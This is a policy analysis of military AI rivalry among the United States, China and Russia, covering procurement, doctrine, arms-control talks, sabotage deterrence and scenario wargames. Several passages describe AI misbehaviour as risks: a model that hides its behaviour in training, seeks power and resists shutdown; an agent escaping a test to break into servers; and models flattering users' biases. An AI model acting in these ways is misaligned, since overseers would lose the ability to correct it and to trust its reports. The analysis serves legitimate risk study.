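China may not overtake the United States, which could adopt military AI just as quickly. The United States has far more compute than China and has already used AI in a war. Yuan (2026) judges in *China and AI-Military Integration* that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

### Doctrine and opinion

The boldest predictions come from individual authors, and the PLA has not adopted them as plans. In a 2021 book, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expect AI to do mostly routine work, such as intelligence analysis, until about 2030. They expect small swarms of drones to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and AGI to command whole formations in the distant future. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University thinks that robotic forces will make governments more willing to go to war, because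 they will lose less by fighting.

Official texts are fewer and more cautious. China's 2019 defence strategy describes war as moving towards intelligentization, but the government has published no strategy for military AI. It also keeps secret its military strategic guidelines, which set out the threats its forces should prepare for. The US Department of Defense infers from other Chinese writing that China began revising the guidelines in late 2022, that the revision focuses mainly on the United States, and that the changes are probably minor.

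The PLA's foundational doctrine, the Joint Operations Outline, dates from November 2020 and covers how the services fight together. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999, and Chinese commanders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn. The concept of "multi-domain precision warfare", which PLA authors have discussed since 2021, comes between the guidelines and the doctrine. Under it, the PLA would use networks and AI to find weak points in the American military system and to direct forces from every service against them.

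Xi Jinping's latest instruction fits this cautious approach. On July 30, 2026, he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026).

China's official position is also that AI should not replace human commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published since 2018 in the official newspaper *PLA Daily*. The number stating that a human commander makes the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a faster rise than in the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. The newspaper publishes nothing without authorisation, so the count is good evidence of what the leadership wants officers to hear, but much weaker evidence of what officers would do in battle if waiting for a human decision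 let the enemy fire first.

Lim adds that China is running out of experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim interprets both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as signs that Xi does not fully trust his officers.

### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records are a better guide to current priorities than theory. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related work the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. In many of them, the PLA sought to counter specific American strengths with sensors to find US ships and submarines and technology to counteract US satellites. It also requested deepfakes, software to predict social unrest from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances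 of more than 200 miles.

The study found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests show only what units wanted, and the study does not establish which projects worked.

Contracts are somewhat stronger evidence, because they show that a unit found a supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. The Chinese figures leave out secret contracts, which may include the most expensive projects.

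Spending on AI seems to be growing. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found that AI made up only a small fraction of purchases in 2020. McFaul and colleagues found 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, a fifth more than the 1,039 they found for the same months of 2023.

The contracts also help show whether military-civil fusion is working. Deng Xiaoping began a related policy in 1978 by encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. He wants the PLA to use civilian technology, and he wants its inefficient state suppliers to face more competition.

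State arms companies and research institutes with military ties still lead, making up eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues cannot tell whether the policy drew these firms into military work. A company that sells facial recognition to shopping centres might want to sell to the army even without the policy, as American software companies do.

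Chinese universities also work on military AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed fourteen public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The work included tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

The PLA has also turned to Chinese commercial models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two US House committees described procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees found that the PLA was also interested in AI for simulated cyberattacks, software development and medical records. They reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the developer Zhipu several times, but did not say what the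 visitors discussed. Because Qwen is an open-weight model, the PLA can run it on an isolated network without Alibaba's help.

A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on answers from American models made by OpenAI and Anthropic (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

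There is less evidence of what the PLA has put into service. At a parade in September 2025, it showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft that would fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can show that the hardware exists, but not how many units have it or how well its software works.

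### What Chinese experts found lacking

Specialists who wrote about the practical problems were less confident than the theorists. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, and most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

Data for training AI was a central worry. China has little from combat because it has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises are less intense than battle. Writers from a naval academy complained that some military records existed only on paper. Others criticised China's sensors, its weapons testing, and communications links that might be too slow for battlefield video or vulnerable to cyberattack. Many also distrusted AI itself, because it could not explain its decisions and an enemy could deceive it.

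Language models have become much better since those articles appeared. A PLA unit can now use a good Chinese model to summarise documents or write code without first collecting its own training data. But a language model cannot supply combat experience or make a poor sonar more sensitive. The requests for undersea sensors and data storage in 2023 and 2024 suggest that the PLA was still trying to fill those gaps. American export controls have also made chips a bigger problem since October 2022, after most of the articles were published. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was still seeking advanced American-designed chips.

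Chinese experts' distrust of AI now extends to sycophancy. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that AI models might alter facts to match their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). This could be especially dangerous in an army whose officers fear the next purge and have reason to avoid giving bad news. The PLA also hopes that AI will make up for weak officers, but they are the least likely to notice when the software is wrong.

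### Russia's turn to military AI

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, when its leaders still presented AI mainly as a scientific, social and economic matter. In 2020 Vladimir Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. The government made AI a priority of its arms programme in 2021, and the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. The government updated the national strategy in 2024, and its strategic documents now describe AI as essential to technological independence and sovereignty.

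Putin attributed this shift to rivalry with the United States and NATO. That is a better explanation than the war in Ukraine, which cannot have started the shift because Russia's full-scale invasion came two years after his statement.

Russian ideas about military AI build on Soviet ones. The Soviet military automated parts of command with computer programs that followed fixed rules. Russian authors hope that AI will also learn and cope with incomplete information. They want to use robots to reduce casualties, and some see AI as a cheap way to offset stronger Western forces. Some also estimate that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, but that range is too wide to be much help in deciding what to buy.

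Russian writers are more cautious than Chinese writers about using AI in command. They usually give AI a supporting role and seldom endorse the Chinese idea of "hybrid intelligence", in which officers and machines plan together. In the early 2020s they expected autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years. They also tend to see AI as a threat, since it might help an enemy find and destroy Russia's nuclear forces. Chinese analysts have the same fear about American AI, according to Yuan.

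### What Ukraine taught, and to whom

A pilot with a radio link can fly a cheap explosive drone into a tank without any AI, so the success of drones in Ukraine doesn't by itself show that AI has succeeded there. Autonomy is most useful when jamming breaks the link, because a drone that recognises its target may be able to finish the attack alone. Many Russian scholars think the war has demonstrated AI's revolutionary potential, but in late 2025 Puranen and Kukkola called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" of the war.

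Military scholars also disagree about what to do next. Some conclude that large conventional attacks are futile, and that cyber operations and propaganda can win a war before it begins. Others think that violence, speed and numbers still decide wars, and want to use autonomous drones on a massive scale.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI. Once a weapon works in battle, knowledge of it spreads, and the great powers speed up their own programmes. The paper also reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Russia increasingly relies on Chinese technology, while China, which has not fought a war recently, is eager for practical lessons.

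This account could be wrong in several ways. Observers may credit AI with a success that really came from skilled pilots or cheap parts, and lessons from trench warfare may not apply to a naval war around Taiwan. Armed forces that buy drones after a war may also have planned to do so already. Kempkey and colleagues give an example of this last problem from organised crime. In 2025, news reports alleged that people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to use drones. But cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion.

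The researchers still think small wars probably accelerate military AI competition, but they don't estimate by how much. The Department of Defense's account of Chinese thinking suggests that the war in Ukraine has had a fairly modest effect on China's plans for AI. PLA writers have studied the war closely, but the lessons they draw are about blockades and sanctions as well as autonomous systems. The department expects the new strategic guidelines to mainly continue earlier trends, and China was already pursuing intelligentization before the invasion.

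### Do the militaries copy one another?

Chinese and Russian writers have borrowed heavily from American ideas. In the 2000s, Russian theorists drew on "network-centric warfare", the idea of linking forces through information networks. Chinese authors explain the value of AI with the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a decision-making model developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. China's concept of multi-domain precision warfare resembles the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of every service.

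Any army with more sensor data than its staff can read will want software to sort it, so armies can arrive at similar ideas without copying each other. The PLA's "blue forces" are better evidence of copying. These units imitate the equipment, organisation and tactics of the US military so that other Chinese units can train against them. Officers who study American methods closely in order to defeat them may also adopt the ones that work.

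American planners seem to borrow less theory from China, but they use Chinese activity as a reason for change, as they did with the Replicator drone programme. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States reform its defence purchasing, partly because the PLA buys prototypes quickly. Hegseth ordered faster purchasing a month before their study appeared, so he was not following their advice, though he may have seen similar intelligence.

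Each side can also mistake the other's ambitions for its abilities. In 2023 a Chinese author estimated that unmanned systems would make up 60% of American forces by 2030, yet the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is still a proposal. American readers could make the same mistake with Hu and Sun's prediction of AGI commanders, or with the request for software to control 80 aircraft, since that request may never have produced anything usable. Bresnick found that US officials feared falling behind China in military AI while most of the Chinese experts believed China was behind the United States.

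Each side may overestimate the other's weapons partly out of caution, because underestimating an enemy can be fatal. Officers who want money for drones also have an incentive to describe the other side's drones as numerous and effective. This can create a security dilemma in which each side arms itself against weapons the other doesn't have.

Direct observation can correct some of these errors. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on firsthand accounts from military personnel of several countries who had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. Such encounters can show how well a crew handles its ship, but they reveal less about targeting software that the PLA might use only in a war.

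## Can rivals restrain AI while they compete?

If the United States and China exaggerate each other's AI capabilities, both may take unnecessary risks. Either could slow down alone, agree on limits with the other, or threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Some people think restraint is a mistake and the safest course is to stay as far ahead as possible.

### The case against racing

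Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to defeat, war and the loss of human control over AI. Defeat is the simplest of these dangers, since at most one country can come first and it might be China.

A race could lead to war because faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces to a surprise attack might also let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. A government might also attack first if its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen today, when most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think it would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

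The third danger, losing control of an AI system, would affect the winner as well as the loser. Developers train a model by rewarding its behavior without knowing what causes it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave very differently later. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek both and to resist being switched off. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race increases this danger by taking time and staff away from safety research.

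Nobody can measure how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. They therefore base their argument more on the size of the possible loss than on its probability.

### The case for racing

The strongest argument for racing is that a rival may not stop. If the United States stopped pursuing superintelligence and China went on to build it, Americans would still face the same danger of humans losing control of it. If the technology worked, only China would have it.

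Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country six months ahead can spend up to that long making its AI safe and still finish first, but a country with no lead falls behind if it pauses. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports his claim about safety, since in it a leader with a large enough margin can take every precaution.

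Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. China would also have to wait peacefully while the United States built a technology that could disarm it. An American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, although Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule.

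Both sides of the debate accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic. They disagree mainly about how China would respond to American restraint. Restraint would achieve little if China would build superintelligence regardless, but if China would race only because the United States had, American racing would create the threat it was meant to defeat. China's published plans support the second view for now, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders would do after an American breakthrough.

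The value of a lead also depends on how hard the safety problem is. A six-month lead is plenty if the remaining safety work takes four months, but almost useless if it takes ten years. People who agree on the difficulty could still disagree about whether defeat by a rival would be worse than an AI disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote three supporters of deterrence who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

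### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, had both argued for more military AI. The three call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and deny advocating attacks on foreign AI facilities.

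*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (secretly corrupting a model) to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. It suggests that a standoff under threat of sabotage may be the default, and that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

The threat works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance in time. Satellites can reveal a new data centre, but not whether its computers are serving a chatbot or training a model to design its own successors. Spies might find out, but if they were wrong, their government could attack a harmless project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out changes the proposal would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

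Rivals must also be able to stop the project. A cyberattack might ruin weeks of training, but a developer with a recent backup could resume. A missile could destroy the building, though copies of the model might survive elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project. Supporters could answer that sabotage need not end a project, because repeated small delays might keep either side from pulling far ahead.

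The threat must also be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over a project that looked harmless. They cite two sceptical works, a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND and *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

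Finally, both sides must be able to keep the conflict limited. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply could black out a city, and bombing the site would be an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths but would not determine how the attacked country responds.

These conditions must all hold at once. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 70% chance of detecting its project, a 70% chance of being willing to attack if it does, and a 70% chance of succeeding if it attacks. The chance that sabotage stops the project is then about 34%. Nuclear deterrence can work at much lower odds because the punishment is the destruction of one's country. A government whose project is sabotaged mainly loses a data centre and some time, so if it expected the project to let it dominate the world, it might well accept a 34%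 chance of failure.

### What the two governments have agreed

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment does not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends targets, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems. Other nuclear powers have given similar assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to such a limit, since automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

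At a summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington in September and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

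After the visit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout its report (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

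An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, though it does not limit what either country builds. For instance, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

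Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

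No written statement released after the talks includes Bessent's version, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both could probably accept it without changing anything, since the Pentagon and the PLA already give humans a role in such decisions. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon is "involved" in what it does next. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement.

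The competition continued during the talks. New American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected these limits to test the improvement in relations.

### President Trump's changing position

Trump's public comments on AI risk changed during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Ten days later at the White House, Xi urged him to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). His officials were already discussing guardrails with China (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

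By early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he conceded that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same time (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

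These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules that would bind American companies, since a hotline and a loose understanding with Xi do not. His condition about China also shows how rivalry limits restraint, because it rules out any guardrail that would slow the United States more than China.

### Anthropic's delay

Companies can also hold back without waiting for governments. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's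 reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI's capabilities.

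One objection to Anthropic's six-week delay is that it helps rivals. Six weeks is a little under half of the 93 days by which China's best open-weight model trailed at the start of December. But if OpenAI and Google keep training on schedule, Anthropic may lose much of its lead while the United States loses far less of its own. For the same reason, the delay may do little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters have estimated that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

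Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Better security may even protect that lead, since a competitor that stole a model's weights would catch up at once. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer but criticises Anthropic's wider strategy. He argues that the company, by staying at the front to set an example on safety, also encourages others to race.

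### Verifying a limit on compute

A joint slowdown would hurt each side less than slowing down alone, but each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Compute is probably the most practical thing to limit, because advanced chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. If the two countries banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, inspectors would need to know how many chips each country had, where they were, and what they were being used for.

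Satellite photographs would not be enough to verify compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ calculations per training run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has the computing power of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The campus would need about 80 days to reach the limit at the low estimate and only about 20 at the high estimate. Inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips, and they could still miss smuggled chips at a site they did not know about.

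They would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, since the same chips can do both. Developers could keep records of each training run and let inspectors repeat small parts of it to verify them. This would let a rival's inspectors into a country's most valuable data centres, where they might learn trade secrets or find weaknesses to sabotage. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring required. They add that better algorithms will probably make it possible in the long run to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run at the compute limit could produce an ability that had once required eight times as much compute.

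Sharing safety research would require no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety methods also make a model more useful. A technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably would help the Chinese army as well as a Chinese bank.

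## How do scenario exercises construct futures of AI rivalry, and what have they found?

Planners use scenarios and games to prepare for events that have never happened, such as the United States and China inspecting each other's data centres or fighting a war in which both sides rely on AI. Scenarios are detailed stories of possible futures, and in the games, people or AI models play the rival governments. A scenario can be useful even if it does not describe the most likely future, because it makes an organisation decide what it would do in a situation it would rather not think about.

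*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the scenario method to Herman Kahn, a strategist who helped pioneer it at RAND in the 1960s. Shell later made it famous in business by coping with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

### Four futures from two questions

One popular way to build scenarios is to list everything that could shape the future, set aside whatever seems settled, and choose two important uncertainties that could each go either way. Combining their possible outcomes gives four futures, and the authors write a short story about each. They then ask which policies would work in which futures, and what early signs would show that a particular future was arriving.

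American officials planning for 2030 might ask whether most companies outside the United States and China will use subsidised Chinese AI for most of their work. They might also ask whether chip controls will keep Chinese developers from getting nearly as many advanced chips as they want, whether by buying, smuggling, renting or making them.

| Future | What happens | Policy it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|
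| **Cheap and everywhere** (Chinese AI is the default, controls hold) | Chinese developers are short of chips, so they release small, efficient models that foreign companies run on their own hardware. American models are better, but most users don't need them. | Public money for a good American open-weight model |
| **The Chinese stack** (Chinese AI is the default, controls fail) | Chinese companies have plenty of chips and sell them abroad with data centres and models. Governments that bought the package depend on Beijing for upgrades. | Cheap loans for countries that buy the American stack |
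| **The American stack** (Chinese AI is not the default, controls hold) | American companies sell most of the world's AI. Chinese developers serve mainly their own market and fall further behind. | Keeping the controls, and spending some of the lead on safety |
| **Two blocs** (Chinese AI is not the default, controls fail) | Chinese AI is as good as American AI, but foreign buyers distrust it. The Chinese military has all the compute it wants. | Arms control talks, since neither side can hold the other back |

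The policies in the last column depend on details beyond the answers to the two questions. In "Two blocs", for example, the powers don't have to negotiate. Another author could fill the same row with a military build-up and recommend a bigger Pentagon budget.

Testing one policy against all four futures is more informative. An American open-weight model would win back many users in the first future and perhaps some in the second, but would be a modest waste of money in the third. Chip controls do worse, because in two of the futures they have cost American companies sales without keeping chips from China. But whether the controls hold depends partly on how well American officials enforce them, and planners who treat their own decisions as an outside force may forget that they can change them.

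Giving each future an equal row also makes them look equally likely. Suppose the controls have a 50% chance of holding, and Chinese AI has a 20% chance of becoming the default if they hold and a 60% chance if they fail. "The American stack" then has a 40% chance, "The Chinese stack" 30%, "Two blocs" 20% and "Cheap and everywhere" 10%. An official who gave each row the same attention would spend as much time on "Cheap and everywhere" as on "The American stack", which is four times as likely.

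Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 2026, uses three questions to make eight worlds. One is how easily a country can catch up with a rival's advances, and another is whether China is racing to build the best models or concentrating on adoption. Eight worlds cover more possibilities than four, but few officials could keep them all in mind during a meeting.

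Other authors start from standard plots. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Air Force study that applied four of them to the future of war: growth continues, growth meets limits, a sudden change transforms everything, or the system collapses. Authors may also deliberately choose extreme futures. RAND's eight AGI scenarios focus on the largest effects AGI could have on world order, which RAND calls "perhaps unlikely but significant". A reader who took them as a forecast would greatly overestimate the chance of upheaval.

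### What OpenAI and Anthropic imagined

A team at OpenAI led by Sam Brannen used two questions to make four futures in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which appeared in the company's newsletter, *The Prompt*. The set looks two years ahead and turns on compute and on how widely people adopt AI. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US-China AI Race* explains how OpenAI arranged the futures on its chart:

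| | American compute grows slowly | American compute grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The US leads adoption** | The US Standard | America's AI Century |
| **China leads adoption** | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | China's AI+ World |

In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", China leads in models, chips and adoption, much as in "The Chinese stack" above. Its lead results from relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. The slowdown alone could have put the United States in that corner of the chart, but Brannen's team added the relief from export controls, which made the worst future for America partly the result of a policy it could avoid. "China's AI+ World" resembles "Cheap and everywhere", since the United States keeps adding compute while China wins customers on cost and by tailoring its models to them.

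DataFunTalk correctly concludes that China could win in two of the four futures, but this follows from the design of OpenAI's chart. Because OpenAI made adoption one of its two questions, China had to lead it in half of the futures, whatever its real chances.

OpenAI also states at the outset that only two countries can build AI at scale, so Europe and India appear only as customers. None of the four scenarios includes a war or an AI system that its developers cannot control. OpenAI names electricity shortages, slow permits and political volatility as the obstacles to American success, and it has good reason to worry about the first two because it needs a great many data centres. A blog that republished the scenarios with comments from a Chinese point of view drew the opposite advice from them. It called "China's AI+ World" China's soundest option and gave it a 40% chance, without explaining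 the estimate.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents only two scenarios, and American policy determines which one occurs. In one, Washington tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up adoption, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does not act, Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries from Huawei and Alibaba data centres. Anthropic recommends the policies that lead to the first scenario.

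The scenarios omit two other combinations. The United States might tighten its controls and see China catch up anyway, or leave them unchanged and stay well ahead. Anthropic argues against the first possibility elsewhere in the paper. It cites Huawei's low output and says developers need compute even to discover more efficient methods. Those arguments may well be right, but the scenarios don't test them, because they assume that the policies work.

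Anthropic also expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Games with human players have given some reason to doubt that.

### Branching stories and tabletop games

A four-box scenario shows where a country might end up, with little detail about how it gets there. A branching story supplies the steps. The author starts from the present and moves forward a few months at a time, asking at each point what every government and company knows, wants and would therefore do. When a decision could go either way, the story splits, as *AI 2027* does near its end. Just five such decisions would produce 32 possible endings, so a story with two endings leaves out 30 of them.

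In a tabletop exercise, the players make the decisions. The organisers write an opening situation and give each player or team a role, with goals and resources. In every turn, the players read a briefing, argue about what to do and submit their moves. An umpire works out the results, using written rules, dice, judgement or a mixture, and describes the new situation. The organisers may also add an "inject", such as news of a cyberattack, to which the players must react. After the last turn, everyone discusses what they did and why.

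Players can surprise the organisers, unlike characters in a story, but the umpire still has great influence. If the team playing China in the example above tried to smuggle in a million chips, the umpire would have to decide how many arrived. An umpire who thought export controls were effective might say 50,000, while a sceptic might say 800,000. The rest of the game could depend on that decision, and an observer might then credit the outcome to the players' strategy rather than the umpire's ruling.

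### The Air Force's war of 2035

The US Air Force used such a game to prepare for changes in its doctrine. From April 21 to 23, 2026, the Curtis E. LeMay Center, which develops the service's doctrine, ran a wargame called AFD35 at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. The center's *Air Force Doctrine 2035* describes the game as set in the Indo-Pacific in 2035. The Air Force kept the game unclassified so that people from industry and universities could play alongside officers.

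The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow's Doctrine* describes a game in which teams began by dividing a limited budget among five fields, including AI, quantum science and biotechnology. Their investments unlocked new capabilities, which they built into a force and used over several turns. In the part about supplying scattered bases, the teams set up their defences, and the game then jumped forward in time to show what had survived.

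The players prepared by reading fiction. P.W. Singer and August Cole wrote a series of imaginary conversations between an officer, Josh Haup, and a military language model. In the first, Singer and Cole (2026), in *Setting the Stage*, have Haup drafting a speech in 2030. Five years later he is briefing a commander on a war with China over the Philippines. The instalments for the war itself set out what China has done and what the players need to do:

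| Day of the war | What the story assumes | Task for the players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese cyberattacks close American airspace and corrupt the software that plans military deployments | Restore cyber defences and run an influence campaign |
| 5 | China has air superiority over the Philippines' maritime zone and has badly damaged the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* | Win back freedom of movement in the air |
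| 6 | China is less than a day from attacking Guam, probably with biological weapons among others | Strike first to prevent the attack |
| 7 | Chinese missiles threaten 83% of the Air Force's backup bases | Defend and supply scattered aircraft |
| 11 | After American strikes on the Chinese mainland, China prepares to attack the West Coast | Defend the United States |

In this story, China is an extremely capable enemy that can break standard encryption with quantum computers, drop engineered biological agents from drones and hide sabotage teams in California. Haup's AI rates it highly likely that China could destroy 94% of American military assets and bases in the region within 24 hours. That number is part of the fiction and comes with no evidence, and in the 2030 instalment the AI reports that China's quantum abilities are unclear. By contrast, China's own specialists, writing a few years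 ago, described a military with poor data and weak sensors.

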